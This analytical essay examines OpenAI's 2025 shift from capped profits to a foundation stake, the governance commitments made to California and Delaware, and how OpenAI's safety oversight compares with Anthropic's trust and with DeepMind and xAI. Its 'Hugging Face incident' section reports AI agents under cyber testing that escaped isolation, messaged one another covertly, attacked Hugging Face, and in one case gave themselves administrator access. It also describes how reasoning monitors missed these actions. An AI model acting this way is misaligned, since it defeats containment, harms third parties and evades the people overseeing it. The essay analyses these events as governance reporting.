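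OpenAI had therefore made a bet much like that of Schelling's house buyer, except that it could lose the money if it kept its old structure. These deadlines show that investors wanted the change, but they are weaker evidence that OpenAI had no choice, because its leaders had agreed to them.

Investors do not seem to have insisted on ending the nonprofit's control. Altman said that raising money would "maybe be easier" for a fully normal company, but that the revised plan was "well over the bar of what we need" (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). He still expected SoftBank to invest, and it did.

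### What each side exchanged

The size of the old claims became public at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports testimony by David Schizer, the nonprofit expert whom Musk's lawyers hired. Schizer said that under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have to pay out $275 billion before everyone had reached their limit. Anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit, which also had a small capped claim of $6.08 billion. That was 100 times the $60.8 million at which its intellectual property was valued, the same multiple the first investors got.

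| Holder | Claim under the 2023 agreement | Stake after 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit | Up to $6.08 billion, plus everything above the total of all caps | About 26%, worth $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Microsoft | Up to $92 billion, rising by 20% a year from 2025 | About 27%, worth $135 billion |
| Others | The remaining $177 billion of capped claims | 47%, held by other investors and by current and former staff |

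Microsoft clearly gained. Its stock was immediately worth more than the most it could have received under its cap, even after one 20% increase in that cap, and the stock's value has no upper limit. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also secured access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, until 2032. Under the previous deal, OpenAI could have ended that access by declaring that it had built AGI, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. (Musk's lawyer argued at the trial that the 2023 agreement already covered AGI.) In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, though OpenAI promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services.

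The value of the nonprofit's planned stake rose during the negotiations. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that it would be about $30 billion. In September the board's chair wrote that it would exceed $100 billion (Taylor, *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, 2025). Much of the increase came from OpenAI's rising valuation, but the nonprofit's share of the company grew too. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (Not For Private Gain, 2025) estimates that $30 billion would have been between 9% and 19% of the company. It was written by a former OpenAI employee and three lawyers who had campaigned against the plan.

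### When was the old claim worth more?

A simple model shows what the nonprofit gained and lost. Let V be all the money OpenAI ever distributes to its owners, and C the total that other people could receive under their caps. Once they had reached those caps, the nonprofit would have received V − C. It now receives 0.26V. The old claim is worth more when

V − C > 0.26V, so 0.74V > C, so V > 1.35C (approximately).

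With C at $275 billion, the old claim is worth more if OpenAI distributes more than about $372 billion. That threshold ignores the nonprofit's own small claim, which would lower it slightly. If everyone's cap rose by 20% a year for ten years, C would be about $1.7 trillion and the threshold about $2.3 trillion. The table shows what the nonprofit would receive in each case.

| Money distributed (V) | New stake (0.26V) | Old claim, C = $275 billion | Old claim, C = $1.7 trillion |
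|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $52 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $500 billion | $130 billion | $225 billion | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | $260 billion | $725 billion | Nothing |
| $5 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $3.3 trillion |

The nonprofit now gets something whenever OpenAI makes money for its owners, but it gave up most of its share of the largest payouts. If OpenAI distributes $5 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $2 trillion to $3.4 trillion less than it would have before, which would go to Microsoft, the other investors and staff. The 20% increases in the cap matter almost as much as its removal. After ten increases, the nonprofit would have received nothing beyond its own small claim even if OpenAI had distributed $1 trillion.

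### What the model leaves out

The $275 billion figure for C comes from the 2023 agreement, so it excludes later investors, whose terms OpenAI has not published. If the $6.6 billion it raised in October 2024 had a cap of seven times the investment, for example, C would be $46 billion higher. The 20% increases also may not have applied to everyone, although Schizer spoke of increases for "investors" in general.

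Nobody knows V, and this uncertainty makes the old claim more valuable than the formula suggests. The claim resembled a stock option, which can be valuable even when it will probably pay nothing. Suppose that C is $500 billion and that V is equally likely to be zero or $1 trillion. V then averages $500 billion, and putting that average into the formula gives the old claim a value of zero. But the nonprofit would have had a 50% chance of receiving $500 billion, which is worth $250 billion on average, while a 26% stake would be worth $130 billion on average.

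Under the old structure, the nonprofit had to wait for most of its money until investors had received theirs, and their caps would have kept rising in the meantime. It can sell stock much earlier. Announcing the exchange in *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) stressed that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". This is an advantage, because money for research on AI risks will do more good before AGI than after it. Taylor said the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would spend $25 billion on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but he gave no timetable.

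The Foundation also received a warrant, which will give it more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. That would take growth of about 17% a year. OpenAI describes the extra equity as "significant" but did not say how many shares it would be. A later tax filing showed that the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If those rights are the warrant, the equity and warrant together were worth about 31% of the company. The warrant restores some of the upside that the nonprofit lost, since it pays out only if OpenAI does extremely well.

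Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the 15-year deadline gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution. The old claim had a similar fault, because it paid the nonprofit only if OpenAI made enormous profits. But it had no deadline, so the nonprofit could wait for those profits without losing its right to them.

Buyers usually pay extra for the right to choose who runs a company. The December plan would have taken this right over OpenAI from the nonprofit, so the reported $30 billion had to pay for both control and the profits above the cap. The final deal let the nonprofit keep the right to appoint the corporation's directors, so its 26% stake is a better deal than the percentages alone suggest.

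### Was the nonprofit underpaid?

Schizer told the court that in both 2023 and 2025 the nonprofit gave up significant value without properly assessing what it received in return, Piedmont Exedra reported. In the 2023 deal, he said, the nonprofit's capped claim was only about 2.2% of the $275 billion, while Microsoft's was 15 times as large. He asked whether Microsoft's contribution was "really [15 times] more important".

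That comparison leaves out the nonprofit's right to everything above $275 billion, so it is less damning than it sounds. Microsoft had also risked $13 billion in cash and computing power. When Musk's lawyer remarked on the $92 billion Microsoft might receive, Satya Nadella replied that the lawyer should write "92," or "zero" or "negative!" Schizer's criticism of the 20% increases is stronger. He pointed out that they came out of the nonprofit's share, so the 2023 deal had weakened the nonprofit's claim well before OpenAI removed the cap.

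OpenAI responded with its own experts. John Coates, a professor at Harvard Law School, called Schizer's testimony repeatedly mistaken and said some of his opinions lacked quantitative analysis, according to Local News Matters. Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer, found that 92 of the 100 largest US charities had for-profit subsidiaries, and that most of those he examined had less control over their subsidiaries than OpenAI's nonprofit had over its own. Hemel's findings show that the structure was not unusual, but they are little help in judging whether the nonprofit got a fair price. Coates's criticism is more relevant, since Schizer did not produce a valuation. The court never decided whether the price was fair, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

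Cross-examining Schizer, a lawyer for Microsoft put the Foundation's stake at $200 billion and asked whether it lacked the money to pursue any part of its mission. Schizer answered that the Foundation could have had more. The nonprofit had started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it as the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, but it could still have received less than what it gave up was worth.

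The better defence is that OpenAI would have been worth much less without the exchange. Suppose V is $500 billion, OpenAI's approximate valuation in October 2025, and C is $330 billion, the 2023 total after one 20% increase. The old claim is then worth $170 billion, and the new stock $130 billion. But if investors had refused to put in more money under a cap, and V had fallen to $400 billion as a result, the old claim would have been worth only $70 billion. In this example, the nonprofit gains from the exchange if keeping the cap would have reduced OpenAI's value by more than 8%.

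The cap would plausibly have reduced it by that much, but the funding record does not prove this. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, then the largest venture capital round in history, while the caps were still in place. However, those investors expected a restructuring, so their investment is weak evidence of whether they would have accepted a permanent cap.

OpenAI could also have attracted new money by selling uncapped shares to new investors while keeping the old caps on Microsoft and the first-round investors, who had already paid. The obstacle was probably Microsoft, which had been able to veto changes to the company's structure since 2019 and had little reason to approve one that benefited only others. Part of what the nonprofit gave up may therefore have been needed to get Microsoft's consent.

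The nonprofit was probably underpaid, unless keeping the cap would have driven away a large part of OpenAI's funding. The uncertainty about V strongly supports this conclusion, because the claim the nonprofit gave up was worth most if OpenAI succeeded beyond all expectations. Shortly before the deal, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would leave the nonprofit with more than half the company, according to Transformer. Outsiders cannot confirm such a figure without knowing the later caps and the terms of the warrant.

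### Why control survived and the cap did not

Four parties could have stopped or delayed the change: the nonprofit's board, Microsoft, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have taken OpenAI to court. Altman had proposed the restructuring and sat on the board, which approved the terms unanimously. Microsoft could have refused, but it gained from the deal. Former employees and charities had no power to stop or delay the change, so they petitioned the attorneys general to intervene.

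Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review in October 2024, before OpenAI had published its plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the decision to keep nonprofit control to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. OpenAI also credited its discussions with them. OpenAI had published its preferred plan just over four months before abandoning it, so this is some of the best evidence that outsiders have made its leaders act against their wishes.

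OpenAI's leaders may have had reasons of their own for keeping the nonprofit in charge. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit in February 2025, possibly to fend off a takeover bid by Musk. Such powers can protect a company's management as well as its mission. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. He overlooks the board's attempt to do so in 2023, although its failure partly supports him. By 2025, Altman may have minded the nonprofit's control less, since nearly all the directors who had dismissed him were gone.

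The attorneys general treated the cap differently from the nonprofit's control. Control had to continue in some form for the nonprofit to supervise OpenAI's work, but a financial claim could be exchanged for another of similar value. Jennings listed three aims for her review: the primacy of the safety mission, the nonprofit's control over the new corporation, and fair treatment for the nonprofit in money and access to technology. Keeping the cap was not one of them. She hired the investment bank Moelis to help analyse the deal. In an agreement that also set conditions on OpenAI's governance, the California Attorney General (2025) relied on OpenAI's representation that the exchange was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit.

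Charity law supports this approach, but the approach suited the cap badly. OpenAI had presented the cap as a promise about who would benefit if AGI made one company extraordinarily rich. The public, including people not yet born, would have benefited, and most of them did not know they had anything to lose. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", but nobody could say how much of a possible fortune in 2040 those beneficiaries would give up for $130 billion in stock today. Investors could state exactly what they wanted and withhold billions of dollars until they got it.

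The two safeguards also had different legal bases. OpenAI's founders chose to register a charity in 2015, and after that its leaders could not give up the charity's control of the company without facing the attorneys general. The profit cap was a set of contracts with investors. Only the nonprofit had a reason to defend the cap, and its directors also wanted the investors' money.

OpenAI is unlikely to bring the cap back. In June 2026 it filed confidential paperwork to sell shares to the public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Once public shareholders buy uncapped shares, a new cap would take away part of what they bought, and they could sue to prevent it.

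## What limits OpenAI's leaders since October 2025?

The main new limits on OpenAI's leaders come from a six-page agreement with California, dated the day before OpenAI exchanged its capped shares. Its terms are strong because a committee of the nonprofit can halt any release and OpenAI cannot cancel the agreement alone. The committee has delayed some models, but there is no public evidence that it knew about the problems that led to OpenAI's agents attacking another company in July 2026.

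### What OpenAI agreed to

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), or MOU, between OpenAI and California Attorney General Rob Bonta sets out how the company would govern itself. In return, Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring. Delaware obtained similar terms.

The OpenAI Foundation holds Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the directors of the company, OpenAI Group PBC, and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, merge, or create other shares that can vote on directors.

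OpenAI's corporate charter must require the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide "safety and security issues". On other issues, they also weigh shareholders' interests. Suppose fixing a flaw in a new model would take a month and cost $1 billion in sales. The directors may consider whether releasing the model now would help or harm humanity, but they may not count the lost sales as a reason to release it.

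The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release, so it can respond to a danger that nobody foresaw when writing the thresholds. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and must receive the information its board regularly gets.

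The Foundation must give Bonta's office at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, or weaker Class N rights. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter. At least once a year, the company must publish a report that demonstrates its progress toward the mission. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent.

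### What is new, and what the Foundation could give up

| Term | Before October 2025 | How it could end or change |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors | The nonprofit's board controlled the company directly | The Foundation can give up its Class N shares |
| Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions | The mission came first in all decisions | The company would have to amend its charter, contrary to the MOU |
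| The committee can halt a release | OpenAI's existing practice | The Foundation must notify California before any material change |
| The committee's chair sits only on the Foundation's board | The company had no comparable second board | California would have to agree |
| Notice to the attorney general, regular meetings and an annual report | New as a package | California would have to agree |

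The rule about safety decisions is narrower than the 2019 rule, which put the Charter before investors' interests in every decision.

The committee's power is older than the MOU. The committee could only make recommendations when OpenAI created it in May 2024, and Altman was a member (OpenAI, 2024). That September, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee under Kolter, without Altman. The MOU describes the committee's right to approve the company's safety actions as "consistent with current practice". The attorneys general still made a real gain by turning this internal arrangement into a promise to two states.

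Under the MOU, the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, but the same paragraph allows for material changes to the committee's authority and requires only advance notice, with no minimum period.

The Class N shares are a bigger weakness. The Foundation has power over the company's directors only while it holds these shares, and the MOU lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give them up. Bonta's office would probably get 21 days' warning, since giving them up would normally mean a change of control, but it has no veto. It would have to persuade a court that the Foundation's directors had failed in their duty to the mission. That would be easy if they had given away control for nothing, but harder if they had sold it for a high price or argued, as they did with the profit cap, that OpenAI could not raise money otherwise.

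The annual report is new, but OpenAI writes it and the MOU does not specify what it must contain. OpenAI had not published one by early September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain's (2026) point-by-point review of the agreement.

### Two boards with mostly the same people

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, so the power to remove the company's directors is largely held by those directors themselves. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, the two who don't sit on the company's board would need the votes of four of the other nine to remove a company director. OpenAI says the overlap is a way "to avoid fragmented governance". This is a reasonable aim, because a separate nonprofit board would know less about the business and could end up in constant conflict with the company.

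Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Then Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the safety committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and will recuse himself from OpenAI matters in that role.

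Christiano had warned that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. This suggests that he was not chosen as a director to approve whatever management wants.

Christiano was appointed seven weeks before a deadline. The Delaware Department of Justice had given OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors who were not on the company's board, and OpenAI clearly met that condition. California's wording differs slightly. It calls for "at least one current NFP director", besides Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means October 2025, one of the existing directors should have left the company's board. OpenAI instead recruited someone new, which added an independent director but did not reduce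 the number of people on both boards. "Current" could also mean anyone on the Foundation's board when the deadline arrived, in which case Christiano counts.

The directors' business ties make the overlap a bigger problem. In early September, Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors at the time as having commercial links to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which are also customers. Altman has invested in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers.

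Some of these ties are more serious than others. A bank's chief executive gains little from OpenAI's profits, though he may want its newest model as soon as possible. OpenAI calls every director except Altman independent. The MOU requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's own board judges whether a relationship compromises a director's independence.

### Checking the critics' report card

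In October 2026, critics of the restructuring published an *OpenAI Report Card*, which alleges a pattern of "self-dealing". Its largest example is OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, about two months after the MOU. It lists Altman, Greg Brockman and D'Angelo as holders of Cerebras equity. It also estimates that Altman's stake in Helion, a fusion company in talks to sell OpenAI electricity, is worth about $1.7 billion. It values his stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion in total.

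The report card's figures come from court documents and press coverage. If they are right, the conflicts are large, but that alone does not establish self-dealing, which also depends on whether the people with stakes took part in the decisions and whether OpenAI got a fair price. The MOU requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, but OpenAI has not published the details of its policies, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone with a stake had to stay out of the decisions.

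The report card overstates some of its other charges. It accuses OpenAI of removing safety from the nonprofit's mission. The press did report that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from a mission statement. But the MOU required the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation to stay the same through the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain found no public change to it afterwards. OpenAI therefore seems to have changed how it describes its mission but not its legal purpose, and the rule about safety decisions does not depend on the word "safely".

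The report card also treats the Preparedness team as dissolved, which OpenAI denies. It claims that the MOU requires the Foundation to staff the safety committee properly, but the MOU does not mention staff for the committee. The MOU requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the people and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

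The underlying complaint is still valid. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members are part-time directors. Taylor testified in May 2026 that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". The Foundation has the right to ask for staff, but there is no sign that it has.

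### Has the committee held anything back?

The best evidence that the committee affects releases is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026, which Not For Private Gain quotes. He said, "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay." He also testified that the committee's requests for information had ended up delaying a model many other times, and that the company had not pushed back.

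Few of the other commitments have produced even that much. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, and the delays may have come before the MOU. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's leaders accept the committee's authority, or that the delays were too short for them to mind.

It is also unclear which decisions the committee is entitled to review. Kolter told the Associated Press that it can consider "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only existential risks (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's approval right, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company could avoid review of a disputed launch by classifying it as a commercial matter.

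OpenAI made two larger decisions about its Astra models in 2026, but neither is good evidence of the committee's power. In August, the company could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it expanded safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It released the model on 3 September with stronger protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

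OpenAI's framework did not specify safeguards for critical models, because the company had planned to add them before any model reached that level. In early September, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had designated Astra as critical but had not yet updated the framework. The committee's power to go beyond written thresholds matters most when, as here, the company has not yet written the rule.

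CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described the decision as part of a wider push to slow down increasingly autonomous systems until safety measures caught up. Holding back a finished model is costly for a company that is preparing to sell shares. But both reports present the delay as OpenAI's own choice, so it does not show that the committee overruled anyone.

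### The Hugging Face incident

The new arrangements faced their hardest test nine months after the restructuring, when several models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skills. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. They were supposed to stay isolated from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions.

OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had missed early warnings. The table combines OpenAI's account with details from Not For Private Gain and from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

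| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents began leaving messages for one another | It did not yet know |
| Late May | An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access | The leaders of the later security response did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test | They advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
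| 4 to 7 July | Agents' activity crashed an internal service | It fixed known weaknesses and resumed testing |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents got back onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face | It did not notice the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | It made contact the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 to 21 July | A security alert led OpenAI to its own agents | It stopped the tests, notified Hugging Face and told the public |

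The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

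The MOU gave the committee authority over how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so these tests were within its remit. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee probably did not know, because even the people leading the security response in early July did not understand what the other team had seen. Kolter is entitled to the information the company's board receives, but that hardly helps if a warning never gets beyond a technical team. The 2023 board had a similar problem.

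The committee was also likely to miss the danger under its usual routine. Since 2024, company leaders have briefed it on safety evaluations for major releases. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it might never have come up in these briefings.

Not For Private Gain called OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions. The incident is weak evidence of noncompliance, because nobody has shown that a director put profit first, and the staff who let the tests continue may have misjudged the risk. The rule also has little effect on decisions that never reach the directors.

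### What changed afterwards

OpenAI (2026) announced in July that the committee would oversee the company's review of the incident. It also said that staff were regularly briefing the committee on new security controls, and that these controls were slowing its research. These statements show that the committee was informed after the attack, but not whether it rejected or changed any of management's plans.

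Forlini reported that OpenAI had asked the independent investigators, METR and Redwood, to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Most of the attack happened that week, but the warnings in late May and the advice on 27 June not to stop the test came earlier. The investigators therefore studied the agents' behaviour more closely than the human decisions that had allowed it.

The incident also mattered for OpenAI's next release. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that in a separate test, another internal model from the same family as Astra used material left by earlier agents to give itself administrator access. OpenAI had said that no model planned for upcoming release took part in exploiting Hugging Face. That may be true, but a committee deciding whether to approve Astra would also have needed to know about the other test.

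OpenAI substantially changed how it trains and tests models. It paused some training, isolated its test environments more strictly, and required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. Staff must now pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop or restart a run. It said this work had caused significant costs and delays. Its largest training run was still on hold on 26 August and resumed two days later, according to Not For Private Gain.

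These measures address the failures among engineers and security staff. None of the changes in OpenAI's August account gives the committee its own staff or a way to hear directly from the people who see the first warnings. Christiano's appointment two weeks later gave the committee more expertise, but he also depends on others to tell him what is happening.

### How strong are these controls?

OpenAI calls its structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Its critics at Not For Private Gain called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the original restructuring plan in November 2025, but they now describe the safeguards as notably weaker than those OpenAI had before. The MOU is much harder for OpenAI's leaders to rewrite than a safety framework.

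Other critics doubted from the start that the Foundation would be independent enough to use its powers. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not answer questions about how it would protect that independence. The shared directors are a serious problem for the full board but a smaller one for the committee. In September 2024 the committee's members were Kolter, D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If all four still serve alongside Christiano, he and Kolter need only one more vote to halt a release.

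OpenAI has told employees to expect a stock market listing in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not automatically end the Foundation's control, because the Foundation must approve nearly any new class of shares that could vote on directors. Investors would also buy knowing that their profits may not count in safety decisions. But the share price would publicly show how much value investors thought each delay had cost the company. The Foundation would share that loss, because most of its wealth is in OpenAI stock. In March 2026 investors valued the company at $852 billion, and Not For Private Gain estimates that the Foundation's stake may since have fallen to about 22.3%. If halting a release cut OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.9 billion on paper, nearly twice what it planned to spend in the following year.

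Directors are not allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests in a safety decision, and the Foundation is a stockholder. But a director could argue that the Foundation's money should count because it pays for the mission. The MOU does not address this argument, which would let directors weigh the financial cost of a delay despite the rule.

The controls have some effect, since the committee has delayed releases and the company has apparently complied. The committee's main weakness is a lack of information. Under the existing agreement, the Foundation could remedy this by asking the company for a few technical staff who report to Kolter and can see internal tests and incident reports. Such staff might have recognized the warnings in late May. But if the company called the request unreasonable, the Foundation's board would make the final decision, and nine of its eleven directors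 also sit on the company's board.

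## Do other companies' ownership structures bind leaders better?

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI's other main competitors by letting a trust whose members have no financial stake choose most of its directors. But there is no public record of the trust overruling Anthropic's leaders, and the founders can apparently override it with employees' support. Google refused when DeepMind's founders asked for a comparable safeguard, and xAI dropped the weaker one it had.

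| Company | Legal form in late 2026 | Who chooses the directors | Directors' duty to the mission | Who outside management can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC controlled by a charity | The OpenAI Foundation | Only the mission counts in safety decisions | Two attorneys general |
| Anthropic | PBC with a Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trust chooses a majority, and the founders' special share largely decides the rest | Balance the mission against returns | Large stockholders |
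| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Alphabet's stockholders, with most votes held by its two founders | None beyond an ordinary company's | Nobody |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation | SpaceX's stockholders | None beyond an ordinary company's | Nobody |

### A safeguard refused and a safeguard dropped

When Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board for AI, but it never disclosed who sat on it. DeepMind's founders then negotiated for years for a separate legal structure, because they thought no single corporation should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. They considered a legal form that nonprofits use. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks. Demis Hassabis had told staff in April that the talks were over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior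 Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

DeepMind's founders had little leverage when they sought more distance from Google, because Google already owned the company and was paying for its losses. Their main threat was to leave, and Google could keep control simply by refusing their request. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and DeepMind became central to Google's products. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, controlled the company before the big investors arrived, so Altman had to deal with two attorneys general when he wanted to end its control.

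Stockholders of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can vote to give up that status, so it protects the public only while they want to keep it. Musk founded xAI as a Nevada PBC in 2023. According to CNBC, xAI had dropped that status by May 2024, a few months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and raised $75 billion when it went public in June, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

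### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic wrote an early version of its safeguard into its investment documents in 2021, when it was a new company and could still set the terms for investors, and finished it in 2023. Anthropic argued in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that AI could do great harm to people who never deal with the developer, and that ordinary corporate law makes directors answer only to stockholders. It wanted some directors to answer to someone else as well.

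The trust therefore holds a special share, Class T, which earns no money but lets it elect and remove directors. At first it could elect one of the five directors, and that number grew with time and with the money Anthropic raised. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, describes it as a "purpose trust", whose trustees serve a stated purpose rather than particular beneficiaries. Their purpose is the same as Anthropic's, to combine the pursuit of profit with the responsible development of AI. They can ask the company for information and resources, but it may refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' secrets.

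The trust has five seats, and trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and since then the sitting trustees have elected new ones after consulting the company. By October 2026, the only original trustee left was the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Paul Christiano, another of the original five, is now a director of the OpenAI Foundation. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists three other trustees: Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that the trust looked like "a good governance body,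 not an AI safety body". This matters less than it would for OpenAI's safety committee, because the trustees choose directors and do not approve models, but they still need to recognize when a director is failing at safety.

The trust gained its majority on the board when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis, but then lost one of its directors when Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists six directors in early October. The trust's three were Narasimhan, Reed Hastings of Netflix and the former White House official Chris Liddell. The others were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The trust had left its fourth seat empty for more than four months.

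This mattered because the chief executive breaks ties. If the board had split three to three over a release, Amodei would have decided it. He could not have broken a tie if he had a conflict of interest, presumably including in a vote on his own dismissal. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat.

The trust also doesn't seem to have a veto of its own. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes it as able to block important decisions. But according to loops, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation only entitles the trust to advance notice of certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The trust would then have to rely on its directors to stop them.

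### Who can overrule the trust?

Stockholders can change the arrangement with the trustees' agreement, or without it if a large enough supermajority of stockholders agrees. Anthropic called the stockholders' power to act alone a "failsafe" in case it had not got the experiment right the first time, and it made the required supermajority grow as the trust gained power. For years it did not publish the details. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

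The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried thinks the arrangement is workable because of the failsafe. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, describes a paper Fried wrote with Idan Reiter about people who can override investors to protect a company's mission. They found only three companies that had tried giving people this power: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

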